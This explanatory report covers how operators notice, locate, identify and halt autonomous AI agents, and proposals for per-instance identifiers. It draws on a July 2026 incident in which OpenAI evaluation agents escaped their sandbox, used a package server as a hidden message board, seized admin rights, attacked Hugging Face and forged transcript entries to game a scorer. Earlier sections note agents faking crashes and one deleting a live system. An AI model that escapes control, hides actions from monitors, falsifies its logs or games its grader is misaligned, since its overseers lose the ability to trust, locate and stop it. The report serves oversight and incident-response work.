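# Keeping autonomous AI agents locatable and recoverable after they go astray

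## Why agents get lost and what recovering one requires

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools that let it act as well as answer questions. It can edit files, run commands, send messages and start other agents. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and is answerable for it. An agent may work for hours or days on machines that belong to someone else, and its operator can lose track of it while it is still running. This is unlikely with a chatbot, which does nothing between questions.

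Most agents get lost for mundane reasons, such as a dropped connection, a forgotten job, or a copy that nobody recorded, but some escape. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the open internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four days passed before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Recovering a lost agent means finding out that it is missing, working out where it runs and whose it is, and stopping it. How hard that is depends a good deal on what the agent consists of.

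### The parts of an agent

An agent is a stack of parts rather than a single program on one computer, and the parts often belong to different firms. The bottom layer is the model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model writes. Every copy of a model has the same weights, whoever is using it. The next layer is the program that runs the loop around the model. Engineers call it the harness or scaffold, and *SIA* (2026) defines it as every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output.

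*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the agent loop. When an event arrives, such as a message from the user, the program collects the session history, any saved notes and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments. The program extracts this request, runs the tool, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. Only the program directly accesses files or bank accounts, so the program and the model can run on different continents.

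Memory is whatever the program saves for later, such as transcripts, notes or a database. Credentials are the keys, tokens and certificates that a service checks before it lets an agent act. The program needs only the computing power of an ordinary laptop, but a leading model needs a data centre. Running an agent also takes money. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Signals in the Noise* that a highly active agent produces more than five million tokens (fragments of words) a day, which costs around $75. That is little for a company, but an agent with no operator would have to find the money or break into someone else's machines.

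These parts can be separated, and some designs depend on this. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines what persists at time *t* as a triple, $P_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)$, where $I_t$ is a record of the agent's identity, $M_t$ its private memory and $B_t$ its code, prompts and tools. The model, the harness and the host machine are outside the triple, so an operator can replace any of them and still have the same agent. Presumably, anyone else who holds the triple can do the same. Destroying the host machine therefore does not by itself destroy the agent.

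### What outlives the process that began it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a large code base. The agent starts ten sub-agents, which Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines as isolated instances that each take one task and return only the result. The agent also schedules a nightly job like the example in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, which takes the top bug from the list at 2 a.m., attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request (a proposed change for a human to review). The developer then closes the terminal window and goes home.

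What is still running depends on settings the developer may never have looked at. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a repeating task that belongs to an open session stops firing when the session exits. It also deletes itself after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. If the developer put the session with the ten sub-agents in the background, a supervisor process keeps it going with no window open, as Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains. Putting the computer to sleep pauses the session, and a full shutdown stops it. The screen that lists background sessions has no separate rows for sub-agents, so all ten and their parent appear as one line.

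If the nightly job is a cloud routine, it runs on Anthropic's servers, not the laptop. It runs without approval prompts, and its commits and messages go out under the developer's name. Anthropic warns that a green status beside a run means only that the session started and exited without an infrastructure error, so the task itself may have failed.

People often want an agent to keep running unattended, as with a nightly job that works while they sleep. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, class coding agents as operating systems because they divide a machine's processes and files among several activities, mediate between programs and outside resources, and keep state from one session to the next. *Prime Agent* (2026) hands its sessions to a daemon, a program that runs permanently in the background, so they all keep running after the user closes the window. *AgentEvolver*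 (2026) requires a parent to stop its children and wait for them before it reports its own exit. If a deadline passes first, the identities of any children that have not stopped remain visible. Without such a rule, a parent can end and leave orphans, which are processes or sub-agents that still run after the one that started them has gone.

Stopping an agent's processes is the easier part of recovering it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise an agent's authority, including delegated credentials, queue records, timers and reservations with outside providers. The developer in the example could end all eleven instances on Wednesday and still find a new pull request on Thursday if one of these carriers remained.

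### Four explanations for silence

Suppose instead that by Wednesday morning the developer has not heard from the agent since midnight. The agent may have crashed. The network between them may be down, in which case the agent may be working normally, or may have stalled at its next call to the model if that call needed the same connection. The agent may be working but silent, because one command is taking hours or because nobody configured it to report. It may also be avoiding contact.

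These look the same to the developer. Crashes, cuts and delays are an old problem in distributed computing. O'Reilly's *Chapter 9. Failure Detection* explains that it is impossible to tell a crashed process from a very slow one without assumptions about timing. Engineers therefore reserve words like "dead" for a process that has stopped completely, and call one they only suspect "unresponsive". Heartbeats, small messages that a process sends at fixed intervals, put a time limit on the waiting but don't show why the process went silent.

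A newer difficulty is that agents can avoid detection. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that classical failure detectors rest on the assumption that a process is either up or crashed and that an observer can see which. But an agent can fabricate a success, delete the evidence of a failure, or even imitate a crash. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions deployed agents that faked a crash when they faced impossible constraints.

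The ambiguity matters because each case calls for a different response. Restarting a crashed agent is usually sensible. Restarting one that is only cut off produces two instances with the same task and credentials, and both may pay the same invoice. Killing a slow agent loses a night's work. An operator who assumes an evasive agent has crashed will stop looking for it.

### Losing contact and misbehaving

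An agent can also report on time while it does damage. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for status reports, treats being alive as only the first dimension of an agent's state and considers its health and tasks separately. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, causing a thirteen-hour outage. In cases like this, everyone knows which system is acting, and the difficulty is recognising that it is doing something wrong.

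An agent can also be lost while behaving well, like a nightly job that keeps following its instructions after its developer has forgotten it. Lost agents and badly behaved agents need different remedies. Even a perfect location signal would not have revealed the problem with the Amazon agent, which was where it was supposed to be, and a monitor that checks an agent's work for signs of trouble is no use once the connection is gone. One condition can lead to the other. An authorised agent that begins to acquire outside computing power, which Bollinger and colleagues single out as the transition to watch for, is on its way to being both lost and badly behaved.

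### Notice, locate, identify, halt

Recovering an agent involves four tasks: noticing that it is missing or that it is running when it should not be, locating it, identifying the instance and its operator, and halting it. This is the natural order, but it can vary. An operator may know from the records that the seventh sub-agent is missing without knowing where it is. The victim of an intrusion may know which machine the traffic comes from but not whose agent is behind it.

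Software does not have a location in the way a ship does. AIs lack bodies, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts it, and even a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different parts of the world, so the chip's position is seldom useful. A searcher wants to know the host, meaning the machine on which the loop program runs; the account under which it runs, which usually leads to whoever pays; and the provider that answers its calls to the model.

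Where an agent's parts and records are, and who controls them, depends on the deployment. A company's own cloud agent may keep its memory and tools in an environment the company governs. When an agent is built into a vendor's product, the vendor has the full records and the customer sees a filtered view of them. A coding agent that calls a model over the internet runs partly on the user's laptop and partly on the model provider's servers. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware has no provider or bill to trace, so finding it means finding a physical machine. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats the case where such a system has reached only a few data centres as the optimistic scenario; shutting it down is much harder once it has spread across personal computers.

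Identifying an agent takes more than the name of its model. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the identity of the model, which every deployment of the same weights shares, from the identity of the workload, which is one execution on a particular host under a particular cloud account. One configuration may be running as thousands of workloads at once, and the operator may want to stop only one of them.

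### Where an agent can be stopped

The four main places to act are the process, the credential, access to the model, and the machine. Perez divides these more finely into six sites, from the model down to the power supply, and observes that a halt at any single site does not stop the whole system, partly because the program and the model usually run on different firms' servers.

| Where | What a halt there does | What can survive it | Who usually controls it |
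|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Ends the program that runs the loop | Orphans, scheduled jobs, credentials; a fresh start on another server | Operator or cloud company |
| Credential | Makes services refuse the agent's requests | Other credentials; work that a service has already accepted | Whoever issued the credential |
| Model access | Leaves the program's calls to the model unanswered | The program itself; tool calls already under way; a switch to another model | Model provider |
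| Machine | Cuts the power or the network connection | Copies and jobs elsewhere; the logs may not survive | Owner of the hardware |

The choice among them partly determines who else is harmed. Withdrawing a credential affects only the agent if the agent has its own, but may also lock out the user if the agent acts through the user's accounts, as the nightly routine does. Withdrawing model access can affect even more people. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. Halting an agent at any of these points also does not recall emails it has sent or reverse payments it has made.

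Halting also includes checking that the agent has stopped. This requires evidence that none of its instances or queued jobs can still act and none of its credentials can still be used. An acknowledgement that someone sent a stop command is not enough. Zhu and Wang class a case with missing evidence as "indeterminate", and under their scheme it cannot become a success just because time has passed.

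### How much depends on the agent

The most useful way to sort mechanisms for finding or stopping an agent is by whether they rely on the agent's cooperation. Cooperative mechanisms include a heartbeat the agent sends, a beacon it carries, a stop command its loop has to read and obey, and a rule for what it does when contact is lost. They are precise, use few resources, and work well for agents that are merely slow or cut off. A crashed agent cannot cooperate, but its silence correctly signals trouble. If an agent avoids contact, these mechanisms may return no information or false information.

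Service-enforced mechanisms work only while an agent needs the outside service that enforces them. A service can reject an expired credential, and a model provider can close an account, whether or not the agent cooperates. But an agent with a second credential, or its own copy of a model's weights, may not need that service.

Independent mechanisms work without the agent's cooperation or a service that it has to pass through. Examples include cutting the power to a machine and watching network traffic from outside for signs of an agent. These mechanisms rely on the physical fact, stated by Arbel and colleagues, that an AI cannot run without computing power. They tend to be slow and imprecise, and switching off a machine requires that someone has found it and has the right to switch it off.

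A product's description does not always make clear whether a mechanism is cooperative or service-enforced. Even a heartbeat that the loop program sends without the model's involvement can depend on the agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues stress that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. That authority normally extends to editing or ending the user's other programs. A watchdog program that runs on the agent's own machine, under the same user account, is therefore cooperative. To count as service-enforced, it would have to run somewhere the agent's credentials do not reach.

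## How OpenAI found and stopped its escaped agents in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reached the internet through flaws in a shared package service during an OpenAI evaluation. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

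Most of the public evidence comes from the two companies and one outside review. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

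As far as these accounts show, the agents' programs and models never left OpenAI's servers. The agents sent out requests, many with other people's credentials, and left small scripts running on other companies' machines. This should have been close to the best case for a search, since OpenAI owned the models, the machines they ran on and most of the records.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another, but they found a way to communicate through the package service, an internal copy of Artifactory from which sandboxes fetch software. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

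The next warning reached the security staff on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a scan across the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A heartbeat or a beacon would have told them little more, since they had already located the behaviour and identified the evaluation behind it, but they had no rule that made stopping the default.

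The day before that alert, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Responders discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had caused an outage. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, only about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined.

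OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. OpenAI writes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post that they "should have". The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which summarises Reuters reporting, offers a partial explanation. OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once on a separate system that it did not monitor by default, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the reports contained inaccuracies but gave no examples.

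### From the escape to the alert

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. The Decoder reports that the two companies first communicated later, at about 20 July.

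OpenAI's own alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a different attack. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems after 13 July, and the monitoring tool detected unusual use of identities linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which might let an agent interfere with its own monitoring.

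OpenAI's dates and timestamps give these intervals:

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see the message board (about 26 May) | Security alert (27 June) | About 32 days |
| Security alert (27 June) | First secrets taken from Hugging Face (11 July) | 14 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild (8 July, 00:06) | First secrets taken from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) | 3 days 4½ hours |
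| First secrets taken from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) | OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | 8 days 7 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | Responders begin stopping runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert (19 July) | Last known checkpoint shut down (29 July) | 10 days |

OpenAI made the link nine days after the first intrusion and four days after the disclosure. It might have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, because the investigation that led to the link began with the alert of 19 July.

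### What Hugging Face could see

The attack on Hugging Face was clearly automated. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with command servers that moved among public services. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether someone had bypassed the safeguards of a hosted model or was running a downloaded one. It reported the matter to law enforcement.

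Its later technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the evidence came from a machine that neither company owned. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left an application open to the public, and the agents launched their attack from it. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own.

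The number of actions made the logs slow for people to analyze. Most of the actions failed, and Hugging Face said the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" (quoted in Constellation Research, *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*). Hugging Face turned to AI for help, but Anthropic's models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own hardware. It estimates that this cut days of analysis to hours.

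On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems and asked Modal to do the same. It did not need to know whose agents they were to do this. Wijk and colleagues found agents noticing that their keys had stopped working. One mistook the refusals for a service overload and decided to wait. This service-enforced halt worked, but only on Hugging Face's own systems, and agents kept going inside OpenAI for six more days. The halt also came late. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and one of the improvements Hugging Face announced afterwards was to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

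### How the two cases turned out to be one

OpenAI's investigators examined a file that the agents had stored on a public platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The file led them to a single account there, where the agents had been storing files that included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible for it.

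A stolen credential proves little by itself because several attackers can have the same one. But Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1, and together these made coincidence unlikely. Hugging Face's evidence pointed to OpenAI, which had the records of the evaluation. If Hugging Face already had the hostname by 17 July, the two companies could have made the match when OpenAI first got in touch.

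Working out which agent had done what was harder. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design, so a log entry made with it did not by itself show which workload had sent the request. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential in the July rebuild, but agents could write to the new message board without any credential, so its entries showed even less about who wrote them. Agents chose their own names on the board, and impersonation became enough of a problem that they devised a way to sign their messages.

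Wijk and colleagues therefore had to trace messages by searching the agents' transcripts for the action that had written each one. They tested this on a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If each instance had had its own identifier, much of this work would have been a simple lookup.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

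OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, whereas both companies had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have received full marks without leaving the sandbox. Their instructions were to use only the weakness specified in each task, though Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue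 AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt.

The more worrying finding for anyone who has to recover agents is that some agents developed a way to run one command while their transcript showed another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain such false entries. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at human staff, though they add that they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

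The investigators also found that a large share of the agents on the board, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Nobody has explained the halt, but Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the agents, because they had not mentioned any budget about to run out. OpenAI did not yet know that an attack was under way. Activity dropped sharply, but the remaining agents still had the message board and the stolen credentials, and they continued into the next day.

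The review is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading, and caught those agents making a number of errors. The review covered events only up to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response, so the account of how OpenAI halted the agents comes from OpenAI itself, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. State officials may add to the record. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that others had asked it to preserve documents.

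### Halting the agents in stages

OpenAI stopped the runs on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (groups of containers that run together) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. Later that day OpenAI blocked all launches of ExploitGym, and it later removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also reinstalled the compromised machines it knew of and began rebuilding their cluster.

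The clean-up had to go this far because other agents could use what the escaped agents left behind. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used them to create a new administrator credential. Those keys were carriers, as Zhu and Wang use the term, and would have outlasted every process that took part in the attack.

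Shutting down the model itself took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all workloads on the research model's family had shut down, and it locked the weights away. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, which suggests that the first shutdown had not covered everything. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family. The checkpoint had little traffic, which is presumably why staff had missed it.

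OpenAI could act at all four places where an agent can be stopped, but it still needed ten days from the alert to reach the last known piece. OpenAI does not explain how it established that nothing else was running.

### New rules and a claim made in hindsight

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Before the incident, these monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident occurred. OpenAI now requires them for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators.

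OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the alert was genuine but the run continued, so a rule like this could have changed the outcome if OpenAI had graded the alert as one of the most severe.

OpenAI was still developing two other measures when it described them in late August. One would automatically terminate an evaluation if nobody answered the page within a short time. The other is a set of tools to find and stop runs across the whole company by type of workload, agent or evaluation. Responders would have found these tools useful during the ten days it took to reach the last checkpoint. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Meanwhile, Help Net Security reported that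 a significant number of workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly and at length. But OpenAI writes in the same blog post that it had improved the monitor's ability to catch such behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". A monitor tuned on an incident should detect that incident, so the result shows much less about how well it would detect the next one. OpenAI's claim also omits the false alarm rate, which matters a good deal in an evaluation where tens of thousands of agents have been told to hack something and each serious alarm may pause the work.

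A page also works only if someone acts on it. If the margin was little more than a day, the page would have arrived after the agents reached the internet but before they entered Hugging Face. Staff would then have had time to stop them, provided they judged the alert differently from their colleagues in June.

The monitor also depends on the agents, because it works best when they reason in plain words about what they are doing, as they did in July. Wijk and colleagues found that agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. One agent supposed that its thoughts might not be logged.

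## Identifiers that trace an action to one agent and its operator

An identifier lets someone trace an action, such as a file deletion or a strange login, to the agent that took it and to that agent's operator. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential in July 2026, so it could not be used to trace actions this way.

### What an identifier has to pick out

An investigator may want to know an agent's model, model version, instance, task and operator, but only the instance is unique to that agent.

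| Level | What an investigator learns | Which agents share it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which developer to ask | Every agent that runs on the model |
| Version | Whether a known fault applies | Every agent on the same release |
| Instance | Which running copy to halt | None |
| Task | What the agent had orders to do | All agents on the same job |
| Operator | Who can explain or stop it | All of that operator's agents |

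*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one user's chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if their instructions differ, or if one is hijacked or malfunctions. The proposed ID combines a unique string that refers to the instance with information about that instance, such as the company running it, its past incidents and any other instances it has created.

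A model's name cannot identify the agent behind an action, since any program can put any name in its requests. A hash of the model's weights is a short string calculated from the weights file, and in practice two different files never give the same one. The hash can therefore identify the model, but not which copy of it acted, because all copies are the same file and have the same hash.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribute $a$ as an identifier if it has a value for every agent and $a(x_1) \neq a(x_2)$ for any two different agents. It is only a "partial identifier" if several agents share at least one value $v$, so that $|\{x : a(x) = v\}| > 1$. Hashes and version tags are partial identifiers, so they can show which agents to recall when a release is faulty, but not which of a thousand copies deleted a file.

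Outsiders also have trouble checking a hash of the model's weights, because the operator registers it once and keeps the weights private. Nobody else can confirm that the agent still runs on them. Ramil and colleagues propose watching for changes in the agent's behaviour instead. In their example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and a response time of 280 milliseconds sets off an alarm because the difference of 80 exceeds the tolerance of 45. They accept that a slow network could cause a false alarm and that a replacement model only 30 milliseconds slower would pass.

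Some identity schemes give each agent a pair of cryptographic keys to make it unique. The agent signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But if the private key is stored in an ordinary file, someone who copies the agent can copy the key too, and the copy then has the same identity as the original. *AI Identity* concludes that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to hardware.

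Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case set in 2030. A home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and the copies bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI wants to know why the house has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved a route, but nobody claims the agent. Many agents could share that name and build number, and any agent could have copied them.

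Tying an action to a human is what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means dividing AIs into lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They give six reasons why this is hard:

- Agents work in swarms.
- Models from different companies cooperate.
- An agent's parts can change one by one until none of the originals remain.
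- Some instances last for minutes and others for years.
- Copies may inherit different parts of the original's memory.
- Outsiders have to infer goals from behaviour.

An operator looking for a lost agent can mostly ignore the agent's goals and count processes and credentials instead. But shared goals affect whether a halt works. When a large share of the July agents stopped at once, the others carried on with the same attack. An identifier is therefore more useful if it also records which agent started which, as Chan and colleagues propose with links between "ancestor" and "descendant" instances.

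### How a signed identity works

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design, which Ganesan has not yet built, for the full sequence from issuing an identity to tracing an action. The design centres on an authenticator, a program that runs separately from the agent and keeps private keys in secure hardware, so the agent never holds a key.

1. **Issue.** The authenticator creates a key pair for one agent and one service. It then shows a named person a plain-language draft of a mandate, which is a statement of what the agent may do. The person signs the mandate with a passkey, the kind of cryptographic login that many phones and laptops already support. The service stores the public key and links it to that person's account.
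2. **Contents.** The mandate names the agent's key, the services it may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh human approval, whether it may delegate, and when the mandate expires.
3. **Check.** The authenticator signs each request and includes a counter that goes up every time. The service confirms that the credential is still valid, that the request is new and meant for this service, that the signature is genuine and that the counter has risen. A counter that has not risen suggests a cloned key, so the service revokes the credential. It then compares the action with the mandate and, if everything matches, issues a short-lived access token.
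4. **Delegation.** A sub-agent gets its own key and a child mandate, which may only narrow the parent's services, actions and expiry date. Authority therefore shrinks with each step down the chain.
5. **Tracing.** The authenticator records which agent did what, to which target, and under whose mandate. An investigator starts from the service's log, finds the credential, follows the mandates up from child to parent, and arrives at the signature of a named person.

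The record is hard to falsify because the authenticator signs it with its own key. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, and every service receives the latest hash, so others can prove that an entry was deleted. The July agents, by contrast, could falsify their own transcripts. But Ganesan's authenticator would handle only actions that need a credential, so the record of local actions, such as editing a file, would depend on the agent's own harness.

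The service enforces this mechanism, so it works even if the model tries to get around it. But Ganesan leaves attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine out of the threat model, and concedes that such an attacker could defeat the check on which process is asking for a signature. That is a serious gap for recovering escaped agents, because the July agents gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's servers.

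Step 4 is also further from everyday use than the other steps. *AI Identity* finds that OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, handles one step of delegation well but has no way to chain several. It therefore can't handle an agent that starts a sub-agent, which in turn starts another.

A valid signature also doesn't show who was operating the agent or whether someone had altered its code. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) raises both problems and proposes combining a biometric check on the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program is running. Ganesan's highest assurance level also covers the code, but it requires a processor that isolates and measures the agent's software. Developers' own machines typically reach only the level below.

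### One log line under two kinds of credential

Suppose that the seventh of the ten sub-agents tidying a developer's code base deletes the wrong branch, a separate line of work in the code, at 2:14 in the morning. If the parent and all its sub-agents use one shared key, the code host's log might contain this line:

```
02:14:07  credential=team-key  action=delete  target=release-branch
```

With one credential per instance, and with the mandate details added, it might be:

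```
02:14:07  credential=tidy-07  mandate=m-107  parent=m-100
          approver=dev-42  action=delete  target=release-branch
```

The shared key leaves eleven suspects, plus anyone who has stolen the key and the nightly job if it uses the same one. To narrow them down, the developer has to search the transcripts for the command, as the outside investigators did after the July incident, and this works only if the transcripts are accurate. With the longer entry, the developer can look up `tidy-07` and see that its mandate came from the parent agent's mandate, which `dev-42` had signed.

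Revoking `team-key` stops everything that depends on it, including the ten agents that did nothing wrong, while revoking `tidy-07` cuts off only one agent. The developer can also revoke every mandate that descends from `m-100` if the fault lies in the original instructions.

Neither entry proves that the seventh sub-agent chose to delete the branch. The sub-agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a file, or another program may have used the sub-agent's key. The longer entry still gives the investigator a much better starting point.

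### Proposals and products up to 2026

In 2024, Chan and colleagues argued for AI system IDs by comparing them to aircraft tail numbers, which can be used to look up each aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Without an ID, an investigator might not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Existing labels were too coarse, since user accounts do not distinguish among one user's AI systems, and access tokens usually identify a user or a device and do not carry over between services. But the paper recommended only limited experiments, mainly with agents that handle money or contact people.

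A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divided the work into identity binding, which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company, and certification, which verifies claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. The agent ID combines the results of both. The paper also notes that IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, so an operator who adopts them early may gain little.

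Governments and companies have since taken up the idea. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents, one of which is traceable identity. This principle, which is not binding, calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that are limited in scope and lifetime and that the agent cannot transfer. Other parties should be able to check which agent they are dealing with, attribute its actions afterwards and intervene if it malfunctions. Under the principle, developers build the systems that issue credentials, deployers manage the credentials, and cloud platforms tie them to a trusted environment so that a stolen credential fails elsewhere.

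In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a project on agent identity. *AI Identity* judged NIST's concept paper sound in direction but found no guidance on implementation in it. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates.

Signed web requests are already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs each request digitally so that websites can check the signature against a public key. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, uses parts of the same standard to verify signed bots. The signature stops an impostor from posing as the ChatGPT agent. But as described, it identifies only the product, not the instance or its user, so a website with a complaint would presumably still have to ask OpenAI whose agent it was.

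Companies can also buy registries for their own agents. Ganesan mentions Microsoft's, which lists each agent in the company directory with a human sponsor, and DigiCert's, which issues certificates to agents with named owners. *AI Identity* also lists Vouched, whose "Know Your Agent" service is modelled on banks' identity checks. *AI Identity* found no product that covers an agent's whole life, and the products it surveyed use incompatible credentials. Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys.

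### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of how many products identify themselves. It is based on public documentation for 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish stable identifying text and network addresses | 7 |
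| Present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 |
| Document a way to pause or stop | 20 |
| Run autonomously with no documented way to stop | 4 |

The four without a documented stop are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Even where a stop exists, some business platforms can only halt all of a customer's agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An operator with one bad agent among fifty would then have to stop all fifty or leave the bad one running.

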